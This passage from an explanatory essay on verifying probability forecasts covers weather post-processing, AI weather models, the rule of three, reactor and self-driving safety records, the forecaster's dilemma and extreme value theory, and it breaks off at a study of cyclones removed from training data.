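Suppose past forecasts give *a* = 1.5, *b* = 1, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1.5, and tonight's ensemble has a mean of 2 degrees and a standard deviation of 1. The corrected mean is 3.5 degrees and the corrected standard deviation is √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5. A bell curve fitted to the raw ensemble would give a 2% chance of frost, while the corrected curve gives 8%. The correction raises the forecast temperature, but it also raises the chance of frost because the raw ensemble's spread was much too small.

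The coefficients come from past pairs of forecasts and observations. For a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has an exact formula. If the observed temperature is *y* and *z* = (*y* − *μ*)/*σ*, then

CRPS = *σ* × [*z*(2Φ(*z*) − 1) + 2φ(*z*) − 1/√π],

where φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* and Φ(*z*) is the area under it to the left of *z*. If tonight's temperature turns out to be 6 degrees, the raw forecast scores 3.44 and the corrected one scores 1.51, which is better. If it turns out to be exactly 2 degrees, the raw forecast wins by 0.23 to 0.93, because it was narrow and in the right place. A computer tries different values of the four coefficients until it finds those with the lowest average score over all the past pairs.

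Gneiting and colleagues tested a fuller version, which weights each ensemble member separately, on two-day forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in spring 2000. The ensemble had five members, so an observation that behaved like another member would fall between the lowest and highest two-thirds of the time. For temperature, this happened only 28.7% of the time. Correcting each member's bias raised the figure to 31.1%, because the members were still too close together. With the full regression, intervals meant to contain two-thirds of the observations contained 68.6%. These intervals were about twice as wide as the raw ensemble's range, but the average CRPS fell from 2.07 to 1.61. For air pressure, correcting the bias alone made calibration worse, because it pulled the members closer together.

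The test was fair because Gneiting and colleagues fitted each day's coefficients only to forecasts whose outcomes were already known. They used the 40 most recent days available. Training periods shorter than 30 days gave worse forecasts because they contained too little data. Forecasts also slowly worsened with periods longer than about 45 days, probably because the model's biases changed with the season. Twenty years later, *COBASE* (2025) still fits this kind of regression to the previous 30 days.

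A *reforecast archive* helps provide data that is both plentiful and relevant. A weather service builds one by running its current model on dates from many past years, using only the information available on each date. The service can then correct a January forecast using errors from many previous Januaries, all made by the same version of the model. For light rain, the last 30 days of forecasts can work nearly as well. The archive matters more for heavy rain, because a typical month has few downpours or none. Reforecasts take a lot of computing, however, because the service has to run its model thousands of extra times.

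Toth, Talagrand and Zhu (2006), in *The attributes of forecast systems*, explain that statistical post-processing can always make forecasts reliable if the record is long enough and neither the weather nor the model changes its behaviour. But it cannot improve resolution, which requires a model that better represents how the atmosphere develops.

### How good US rain probabilities became

The National Weather Service's rain probabilities are among the most thoroughly checked forecasts in any field. An early analysis by Murphy and Winkler (1992), in *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, found them relatively well calibrated, unbiased and skilful. Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, later compared about 1.4 million of the service's probabilities with observations at 734 stations between November 2008 and October 2010. They also set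 their skill scores, measured against the base rate, beside those of the earlier study:

| Days ahead | October–March, Murphy and Winkler | October–March, Bickel and colleagues | April–September, Murphy and Winkler | April–September, Bickel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.567 | 0.469 | 0.365 | 0.358 |
| 2 | 0.376 | 0.409 | 0.240 | 0.295 |
| 3 | 0.295 | 0.329 | 0.210 | 0.223 |

Forecasts in the later study had higher skill two and three days ahead but lower skill one day ahead. The comparison is rough because the earlier sample was much smaller. Broader measures of the atmosphere show the long-run gain more clearly. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports a gain of about one day per decade for forecasts three to ten days ahead, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier.

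The rain probabilities were too low on average. In the warmer half of the year, the three-day forecasts averaged 15.8%, but rain fell 21.9% of the time. Some of this gap may exist because the service's website usually showed no figure when the chance of rain was below 20%, and Bickel and colleagues counted a missing figure as 0%. Most of the probabilities in the warmer half of the year also failed a strict test of calibration. With so many forecasts, though, a gap of one or two percentage points can be enough to fail, and the test treated neighbouring stations as independent although the same storm often wets several of them. Adding five percentage points to the next-day forecasts between 40% and 80% would have removed much of the error. The penalty for miscalibration was small, at about a tenth of the forecasts' resolution.

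Forecasters may not use outcomes to correct their forecasts even when outcomes are plentiful. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim examined 14 months of forecasts from a private company and found poor calibration below 30% and above 90%. The company also avoided saying 50% because it believed viewers would take this as an admission of ignorance. In the larger study a few years later, the company still avoided 50%, and rain followed 84% of its next-day forecasts of 70%. Its forecasts for eight and nine days ahead were worse than stating the base rate. Bickel and colleagues note that recalibration would have given the forecasts positive skill at every range, so the information needed to correct them was available.

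### AI weather models

Post-processing fits a few coefficients to the output of a physics-based model. A machine-learned weather model replaces the physics-based model with millions of fitted numbers, called weights, which turn a description of the current atmosphere into a forecast for a few hours later. During training, a computer makes many thousands of these forecasts, compares each with what happened, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own output as the next starting point.

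The record of past weather is usually a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction that combines old observations with a physics-based model to fill the gaps between them. ECMWF trained version 2 of its machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, on a reanalysis of 1979 to 2022, which covers about 16,000 days. It then trained the model further on its own operational records from 2018 to 2024. Evidence that the model can forecast new weather comes from scoring its forecasts against weather that happened after it made them. A good score on the training years would not show this, since the model's weights already fit them.

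ECMWF (2025) put its machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, into daily operation on 1 July 2025. It produces 51 forecasts at a time and runs alongside the physics-based ensemble. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that the machine-learned forecasts beat the physics-based ones on most measures, with errors typically 5–15% smaller in the medium range, roughly three days to two weeks ahead. For rain, the improvement extended the forecast range by between half a day and a day. The machine-learned models also placed tropical cyclones more accurately but made them too weak. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* adds that the machine-learned models use a 31-kilometre grid, compared with 9 kilometres for the physics-based model, which remains indispensable for fine detail.

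A comparison between two forecasting systems can depend on which record of outcomes is used to score them. For the first day or so of a forecast, AIFS ENS can seem worse than the physics-based ensemble when ECMWF scores both against the physics-based system's reconstruction of the weather. The disadvantage disappears when ECMWF scores both against measurements from ground stations and weather balloons. A reconstruction made with one of the competing models can favour that model, so independent observations are a better test.

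Regular scoring can also show when a model gets worse. Haiden and Chevallier report that ECMWF's advisory committee noted in October 2025 a small decrease in the skill of AIFS and several other machine-learned models over the previous 12 months. The committee did not give a cause. The decrease may not mean that the models had deteriorated, because weather is harder to predict in some years than in others, but ECMWF knew about it within a year and could investigate. In 2026 ECMWF upgraded both its physics-based and machine-learned models, and reported that the new machine-learned model forecast ocean waves substantially better than the upgraded physics-based one. It is harder to tell whether machine-learned models can forecast extremes without precedent in their training data, because the daily scores contain few such events.

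The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) applies similar checks to the National Blend of Models, which combines forecasts from many sources. NOAA scores the blend's calibrated probability distributions with the CRPS and with a version of the rank histogram designed for full distributions instead of ensembles.

### Seasonal outlooks

The same cycle works less well for seasonal outlooks. Each month, the US Climate Prediction Center issues probabilities that temperature and rainfall over coming three-month seasons will be below, near or above normal. *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) checked four years of these outlooks for 102 areas and for seasons starting between two weeks and just over a year ahead.

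As in the later six-to-ten-day outlooks, the definition of "normal" was out of date. It was based on the years 1961 to 1990, and the late 1990s were warmer and wetter. For seasons starting two weeks ahead, the outlooks gave above-normal temperatures a 35% chance on average, but such temperatures occurred 49% of the time. A similar error appeared at every forecast range, and the forecasters had not recognized it in advance. Wilks compares them to a gambler who assumes that two dice are fair when one of them has two sixes and no three.

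The temperature outlooks still contained a little information, since warm seasons were more frequent when forecasters gave them a higher probability. For above-normal temperatures, resolution was about 5% of the uncertainty for seasons starting two weeks ahead and about 2% for those starting four months to a year ahead. For next-day rain probabilities in the warmer half of the year, it was between 26% and 41%, depending on the region. Because these figures compare rain with seasonal temperature, they are only a rough guide to how fast predictability declines with lead time.

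Wilks also worked out how the outlooks could have been corrected. His formula moves the average forecast to the observed frequency and then stretches or shrinks the differences between forecasts:

corrected probability = *A* × (stated probability − average stated probability) + observed frequency.

For warm seasons starting about two to four months ahead, the best value of *A* was 2.6, the average stated probability was 35% and the observed frequency was 45%. A stated 40%, which is 5 points above the average, would therefore become 2.6 × 5 + 45 = 58%. But Wilks warned against applying the correction to future outlooks. He had fitted and tested it on the same four years, and the forecasters had since begun to allow for the warmer climate themselves, so applying it could correct the same error twice.

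Wilks also had fewer independent cases than forecasts. Monthly outlooks for 102 areas produced thousands of forecasts to check, but a typical map showed no more than three main features, and successive seasons overlapped. Four years contain only 16 separate seasons. Hindcasts, forecasts of past periods made using only earlier information, can extend the record, but even the hindcasts of European summers that Siegert studied supplied only 27 outcomes.

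Better models have not removed these limits. Much of the skill in seasonal forecasts comes from El Niño and La Niña, the slow warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific. According to Haiden and Chevallier, their influence was weak in 2025, and ECMWF's seasonal forecasts had only modest skill. The forecasts missed an unusually cold winter over North America but captured the broad pattern of summer temperatures.

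### Five conditions for learning from outcomes

Forecasters can learn more easily from forecasts of tomorrow's rain than from forecasts of next year's winter. Learning from forecasts requires many comparable cases, prompt outcomes and a stable process. It also requires that the forecast not change the outcome and that the record of outcomes not depend on the forecast. Weather forecasting meets these conditions better than most fields do, but it may meet any of them only partly.

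Correcting forecasts of heavy rain requires many comparable cases. One town may see only a few downpours a year, so a service has to combine records from many towns to estimate how far its forecasts are off. But Bickel and colleagues found that the skill of next-day rain forecasts in the colder half of the year ranged from 0.28 in the northern Plains to 0.52 in the Southeast. Toth and colleagues explain that combining places with different errors leaves the local errors uncorrected, but if the service separates those places, it has too few cases to distinguish an error from chance.

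The longest seasonal outlooks take more than a year to check. An outlook issued in December 1994 for January to March 1996 could not be checked for more than 15 months, and by then the forecasters had issued 15 more at the same range. If all of them contained the same mistake, no outcome would have arrived in time to stop the forecasters from repeating it. Hindcasts, which apply a forecasting method to past years, can help because the outcomes are already available. But their designers also know roughly what happened in those years and may unintentionally choose a method that fits those outcomes.

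A process is stable only if neither the weather nor the forecasting system changes too much. The warming climate disrupted the US seasonal outlooks, and upgrades to a forecasting system can also disrupt corrections. In 2025 ECMWF's advisory committee noted that the ensemble's predicted positions for tropical cyclones, once too close together, had become too far apart. A correction that had widened the old forecasts to the right spread would make the new ones worse. Reforecasts solve the problem of upgrades, because the service can run the new version on old dates, but the weather on those dates still comes from an earlier climate.

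A flood forecast can affect whether there is a flood. If a dam operator sees a forecast of high water and releases some of the reservoir in advance, the river may stay within its banks. Anyone comparing the forecast with the river's level would count it as a false alarm, although it may have been right about what would have happened without the release. Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by checking the rainfall forecast instead, because the operator cannot change the rainfall. Forecasts of deaths and damage are harder to check, because warnings are meant to prevent them.

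Missing records do little harm to an evaluation if the gaps are unrelated to the forecasts. Bickel and colleagues were missing about 6% of the possible pairs of forecasts and observations for the National Weather Service, mostly because stations were closed for maintenance or their readings failed quality checks. Tornado records are a bigger problem because they depend on people noticing the tornadoes. If observers search more carefully after a warning, they will miss fewer tornadoes where forecasters expected them than elsewhere, and the forecasts will look better than they are.

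Psychologists have identified similar conditions for trusting human judgement. Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors in judgement, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and others whose quick decisions were often good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment contains regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Firefighters may have both, but people who forecast political events years ahead generally do not. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition is met.

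Their requirements broadly match the need for a stable process, many cases and prompt outcomes. They also recount the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting the people whose illness he predicted. He had plenty of cases and quick feedback, but he drew the wrong conclusion from the outcomes because his examinations helped cause them.

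Kahneman and Klein accepted that statistical methods can outperform experts when patterns are weak, because a formula uses faint clues more consistently than a person does. This gives some reason to think an AI forecaster could use evidence about rare dangers more consistently than a human panel. But the formulas that beat experts were mostly fitted to known outcomes, or at least tested against them. A forecaster can consistently give evidence the wrong weight, and without outcomes to check against, the error may go unnoticed.

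## How many outcomes a small probability needs

A weather service that forecasts rain every day collects enough outcomes to detect an error of a few percentage points. Forecasts of rare events produce far fewer outcomes, and the number needed to detect an error grows as the probabilities shrink.

### The rule of three

Suppose that *n* independent trials pass without the event, and let *p* be its probability on each trial. The chance of such a quiet record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce the record at least 5% of the time satisfies

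(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on an event's probability is about 3/*n* after *n* trials without the event. If the probability were higher than this bound, *n* trials would pass without the event less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that the probability has a 95% chance of lying below the bound, because that chance also depends on what people believed before the trials.

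Showing that a probability is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without the event. If the event happens once, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total.

The rule also limits what a safety test can show. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 5 reportedly covered 2,300 sessions. If a behaviour never appeared in an audit of that size, the audit could at best bound its rate at 1 in 767 sessions. A model that held a million conversations a day could show that behaviour about 1,300 times a day without exceeding the bound. The bound also assumes that the sessions are independent and resemble real use, but the audit's sessions came from only about 1,150 scenarios.

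For reactors, the natural trial is one reactor running for one year. A reactor that runs for 40 years without an accident supports an upper bound of only about 7% on its yearly chance of one. A fleet of 400 reactors would need 75 years without an accident to show that each reactor's yearly chance was below 1 in 10,000, and 7,500 years to show that it was below 1 in a million.

### Reactor accidents, predicted and observed

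The world's power reactors have had severe accidents, so their record gives an estimate of the accident rate as well as an upper bound. They have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total. The best-known accidents with severe core damage, in which the fuel overheats and melts, happened at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is a rate of about 1 per 6,700 reactor-years.

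The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, one accident would be expected in 20,000 reactor-years. Three occurred over about that much operation, but this is weak evidence against the study. If its figure were right for every reactor, the chance of three or more accidents would still be about 8%. Given three accidents, the 95% range for the true rate is about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 per reactor-year.

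The verdict on the study also depends on how people count meltdowns. Three reactor cores melted at Fukushima, but these meltdowns were not independent, because one tsunami disabled all three reactors. Counting them separately gives five damaged cores in all. The study's figure would produce five or more independent meltdowns only about 0.4% of the time, so the study looks badly wrong if the Fukushima meltdowns are treated as independent. Counting partial meltdowns at small early reactors would raise the total further.

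It is also unclear which reactors belong in the comparison. The study examined two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. Operators changed equipment and procedures after each accident, so the 20,000 reactor-years do not come from one stable process. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, cite all three accidents as examples of system failures, which often come from unanticipated interactions between components. A risk assessment that adds up known sequences of failures will tend to miss such failures. After half a century, the record gives some reason to suspect that the 1975 figure was too low, but we can't tell from it whether the figure was wrong by a factor of three.

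### Telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100

The AI forecaster and the sceptic who disagree about a catastrophe differ by a factor of ten. The logarithmic score shows how long it would take to tell which of them is right. On each trial, the difference between their scores is the logarithm of the factor by which the outcome should shift the odds between them. If the sceptic is right and the true chance is 1 in 100, the sceptic's average advantage per trial is

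0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.02303 − 0.00896 = 0.01407.

An observer who starts with even odds and wants to reach 20 to 1, or about 95% credence, needs these advantages to add up to ln 20 = 2.996. On average that takes 2.996/0.01407, or about 213 independent trials. If the AI forecaster is right and the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the average advantage is smaller:

0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) − 0.001 × ln 10 = 0.00904 − 0.00230 = 0.00674.

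Reaching 20 to 1 then takes about 445 trials. At one trial a year, the observer would wait more than two centuries in the first case and more than four in the second.

These are averages, and the evidence arrives unevenly. Each quiet year shifts the odds by less than 1% towards the AI forecaster, while one catastrophe shifts them tenfold towards the sceptic. Suppose the sceptic is right. There is still a 12% chance of no catastrophe in 213 years, and that record would favour the AI forecaster by about 7 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 for the sceptic in that time would take at least three catastrophes, and the chance of that many is only 36%. The expected number is about two, so thousands of people would probably die even in this incomplete test.

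A hundred independent deployments a year would shorten the wait for 213 trials to a little over two years. But if a hundred companies all used copies of the same model, the copies would share any flaw, and the hundred outcomes might provide little more information than one.

If the true chance is 1 in 100, the AI forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by only

(0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081

per forecast. A single catastrophe changes the difference between the two scores by about 0.018, more than 200 times as much. Over a few hundred trials, chance can easily hide the average gap.

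### Judging forecasters by the disasters that happened

People usually pay attention to forecasts of rare events only after a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, prosecutors accused six scientists and an official of failing to warn the public. A court convicted all seven of manslaughter in 2012, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, the press celebrated the economists who had predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that when people judge forecasters only after disasters, always predicting calamity becomes a good strategy, because nobody counts the false alarms. The paper calls this the *forecaster's dilemma*. Loveday and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, for the conflict between honesty and a good score.

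Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance about each outcome. Another gave the long-run average every time. An "extremist" added 2.5 to the first forecaster's figure, a large exaggeration when the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
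|---|---|---|
| Best informed | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist forecaster scored by far the worst across all outcomes but the best on the extreme ones. The same reversal appeared when Lerch and colleagues scored full probability distributions with the CRPS and the logarithmic score. It disappeared when outcomes were highly predictable, because the best-informed forecaster then anticipated most of the extremes, but rare disasters are seldom that predictable.

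Giving disasters extra weight causes the same trouble in a milder form. Suppose an evaluator multiplies the Brier score by 100 whenever a disaster happens. A forecaster who believes the chance is 1% then expects to score best by stating about 50%. If only the disasters count, the forecaster always scores best by stating 100%. An evaluator can avoid this by selecting cases by forecast instead of outcome, for example by examining every case in which the forecaster gave a chance above 10%, whether or not a disaster followed.

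Statisticians have also designed proper scores for extremes. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* adds a weight *w*(*x*) to the ordinary formula:

∫ *w*(*x*) (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*.

The weight applies to a threshold *x*, which the evaluator chooses before seeing the outcome *y*. An evaluator interested in river levels above four metres could give those levels a weight of 1 and all others 0. A forecaster who predicts six metres every day would then be penalised on every day that the river stays low. When Lerch and colleagues applied such a score to the highest 5% of levels in their simulation, the extremist came last with 0.575, but the score barely separated the best-informed forecaster (0.018) from the long-run average (0.019).

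Proper weighting cannot make up for missing outcomes. Lerch and colleagues checked how often a standard statistical test identified the better of two forecasts, and weighted scores generally did no better than unweighted ones. The plain logarithmic score came close to the theoretical limit when one of the two forecasts was correct. This follows from a theorem by Neyman and Pearson. When exactly two probability models are in contention, the most powerful test uses the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to the data, and the logarithmic score measures that ratio. The need for 213 and 445 trials therefore does not come from a poor choice of score.

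In simulations by Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, every forecaster scored 0 when only thresholds in the top 2.5% counted. They had to give the other thresholds some weight to get a useful comparison. In a broader test of ordinary scores, differences between forecasters were often not statistically significant even with a million cases. Reweighting can't help with a yes-or-no question, because all the weight is on one threshold and the weighted CRPS is then the Brier score for crossing it. Weighted scores help only if the forecaster also predicts the size of milder events, which can provide evidence about extremes by extrapolation.

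### Testing software and cars

Engineers met the same arithmetic when computers began to control airliners, with their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a failure-free test could give. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, they found that after *t*₀ hours without a failure,

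chance of surviving another *t* hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours of operation without failure therefore justifies even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of testing.

Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the frequent faults tend to be found early, leaving the rare ones. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of operation.

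In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. If such a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 16 days. A flight-control computer receives at least ten inputs a second, so testers have no idle time to skip. Faster testing also requires a way to check each answer, and checking can take longer than running the program.

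American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 3/1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than theirs. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press article, reports the 275 million figure from *Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND. *Driving to Safety* found that demonstrating reliability could take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and that the test fleets of 2016 would need tens or hundreds of years to drive them. The larger figures apply to harder questions, such as whether a car is slightly safer than a human driver.

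The cars have since driven much further, because companies put them into service before anyone could settle the question about deaths. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. That is strong evidence about these crashes as a whole. For deaths alone, the total is still below the 275 million miles that the RAND test requires, so Waymo would not pass it even with no deaths. Analysts also note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so comparing their record with a national death rate is doubtful.

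The contrast between common and rare outcomes is clearer in Waymo's (2026) report on its own cars in Atlanta. Over 5.4 million miles, Waymo found statistically significant reductions of 86% in crashes with injuries and 94% in crashes that set off an airbag, compared with typical human drivers. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, and a roughly 30% chance of having none. A record with no such crashes would therefore have been very weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer of them.

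### What conservative Bayesian inference adds

Aircraft makers certify a billion-hour limit by combining tests with evidence about how the system works and how engineers built and checked it. In Bayesian terms, this evidence forms a *prior*, a set of beliefs about the failure rate before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini found that the conclusion must depend mostly on the prior. To believe after a thousand-hour test that a system has even odds of surviving a million hours, an observer must essentially have believed in those odds at the start.

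Few assessors can justify a complete prior, which would assign a probability to every possible failure rate. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 95% confidence that the system contains no dangerous fault. The assessor then calculates the least favourable result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for predictions of future failure-free operation.

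A simple case shows the mechanism. Let *c* be the assessor's confidence that the system has no fault, and suppose that a faulty system would fail with unknown probability *x* on each trial. After *n* trials without failure, the chance of surviving *m* more is

[*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *x*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *x*)ⁿ],

and the assessor takes the lowest value for any *x*. When *n* is large, the results are:

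| Prior confidence that there is no fault | Worst-case chance of surviving *n* more trials | Worst-case chance of surviving 10*n* more trials |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% |

For an assessor with 95% confidence looking 10*n* trials ahead, the worst fault is one of intermediate frequency, because a more frequent fault would probably have appeared in the test and a rarer one would probably not appear in the later trials. The worst fault has a 78% chance of going undetected in the test and then a 91% chance of appearing in the next 10*n* trials.

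Bloomfield and Rushby use the first row's starting point to argue that *n* failure-free hours can support about 10*n* more. A developer could then expand in stages, with 10,000 failure-free test hours supporting about 100,000 hours of operation in the first year, and a safe first year supporting a larger fleet in the second. Koopman objects to this approach when it rests on testing and accumulated experience alone, and points out that early users bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the risk is acceptable at every stage if the prior confidence is justified.

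But the table also shows that most of the assurance comes from the assessor's prior confidence. With 95% prior confidence, the worst-case chance of surviving 10*n* trials was already 95% before any test, and the test raised it by only 1.4 percentage points. With 50% confidence, the same perfect test leaves a 40% worst-case chance of failure. If the assessor can't rule out a fault with any confidence, the method guarantees nothing.

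For conventional software, engineers can support the prior by examining the design. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is currently infeasible for machine-learned systems, because developers arrive at the systems' inner workings by experiment and cannot understand them in enough detail. They recommend surrounding such systems with simpler safeguards that engineers can examine. An AI forecaster could supply the missing 95%, but that figure would itself be an unverified forecast.

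Salako and Muhammad describe the method's conservatism as relative, because a prior that is pessimistic for one claim may not be pessimistic for another. The two also report that small departures from independence between trials, which the calculation above assumes, can change the results significantly. A software update or a change in how people use the system can make past outcomes useless for predicting future ones.

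### Pooling different rare events

Pooling forecasts of different events can shorten the wait, because the formula requires independent trials but they need not concern the same subject. An AI forecaster can give probabilities for dam failures, bank collapses, satellite collisions and hundreds of other rare events. If it gave 1 in 1,000 to each of 445 unrelated events next year, and a sceptic gave each of them 1 in 100, that one year would on average supply as much evidence as 445 years of waiting for a single event.

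The objection is right about the forecaster's general habits. Suppose it gives each of 3,000 events a chance of 1 in 1,000. If 30 of them happen, its small probabilities are about ten times too low on average, and a user should distrust the next one. If about three happen, the forecaster is unlikely to have that fault. Such a test could reject a bad forecaster within a year or two, which no single catastrophe could do.

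Forecasts that are accurate on average can still be badly wrong for individual events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 events a 1 in 1,000 chance, when 990 are practically impossible and the other ten each have a 1 in 10 chance. Under both the forecasts and the true probabilities, one event is expected to occur. The forecasts would therefore look calibrated as a group, even though they understate the risk of those ten events a hundredfold. Evaluators can detect this error from pooled outcomes only if they can identify the high-risk events without looking at what happened and have enough of them to score separately.

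Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar difficulty with judging new software by its predecessors. The first source of error is the small sample of earlier products. If a development method has succeeded on all of *n* earlier projects, and the observer started with no information about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or only about 92% after ten successes. The second is that the new product may not belong to the same population as the earlier ones. More data reduces only the first error, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

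Pooled calibration is therefore most informative when the forecaster reached the new probability in the same way as the others, from similar evidence, and nothing known in advance sets the new question apart. A new forecast about one dam among thousands can meet these conditions, but a forecast of an AI catastrophe probably does not. For dams and banks, the forecaster can start from a record of past failures, and good calibration may show only that it uses such records well. For an AI catastrophe, it has no such record and must rely on reasoning that the pooled forecasts hardly tested. Shared causes can also reduce how much evidence the pool provides, since one financial crisis may bring down many banks at once.

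The doubt about whether a question belongs to the pool can outweigh everything learned from it. Suppose that a large pool has shown the forecaster's "1 in 1,000" to be accurate, and that the company is 90% sure that the catastrophe question is like the others. If it is not, the company thinks the chance could be 1 in 20. The overall probability is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059,

or about 1 in 170, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the pool is irrelevant. If the company will deploy only when the chance is below 1 in 300, it would have to be more than 95% sure that the question belongs in the pool, and further outcomes from dams and banks would do little to make it so.

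## Estimating events rarer than any observed

An engineer protecting a town from a once-in-1,000-years flood may have only 40 years of river levels to work from. Those years contain many smaller floods, whose sizes are evidence about larger ones. If the number of floods reaching a given height falls by about 70% with each extra half-metre, the engineer can extend that pattern to levels the river has never reached. The estimate then relies on an assumption that the pattern continues, rather than on observed outcomes at those levels. Weather forecasters and AI developers now make similar extrapolations, and some researchers have tested them against events that were not used to produce them.

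### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such extrapolation. The analyst chooses a high threshold *u* and studies only the amounts by which floods exceed it. For a wide range of processes, these excesses follow nearly the same family of curves once the threshold is high enough, the *generalised Pareto distribution*. If a flood passes the threshold, the probability that it does so by more than *y* is

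(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*).

The scale *σ* determines how quickly floods become rarer just above the threshold, and the shape *ξ* determines how that rate changes with height. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*), and every extra metre makes floods rarer by the same factor. When *ξ* is positive, each extra metre makes floods rarer by a smaller factor than the last, so very large floods remain possible. When *ξ* is negative, no flood can exceed *u* − *σ*/*ξ*.

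Engineers usually want a *return level*, the height that the river exceeds on average once in *T* years. If it passes the threshold *λ* times a year, the return level is

*u* + (*σ*/*ξ*) × [(*λT*)^*ξ* − 1],

or *u* + *σ* ln(*λT*) when *ξ* is zero. Suppose that a river passes three metres twice a year and that *σ* is 0.4 metres:

| Shape *ξ* | 10-year level | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.9 m | 4.6 m |
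| 0 | 4.2 m | 6.0 m |
| 0.2 | 4.6 m | 10.1 m |

The three shapes give nearly the same level for the 10-year flood, but their 1,000-year levels range from 4.6 to 10.1 metres. Forty years of records would contain about 80 floods above the threshold. If the true shape were zero, an estimate from 80 floods would have a standard error of about 0.11, so estimates as far apart as −0.2 and 0.2 would both be within the usual margin of error. If the town builds a six-metre wall because the engineer estimated a shape of zero, and the true shape is 0.2, the river will overtop the wall about once every 50 years. In practice the engineer would estimate *σ* from the same floods, which would narrow the gap between the 1,000-year levels somewhat but not close it.

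### Cyclones removed from the training data

An AI weather model has to extrapolate when a storm is stronger than any in its training data. Meteorologists call a physically possible event that is absent from the record a *gray swan*. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created gray swans by deleting real storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an early machine-learned weather model. They removed every sample from 1979 to 2015 in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure, so this removed almost all storms in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest three of five classes.

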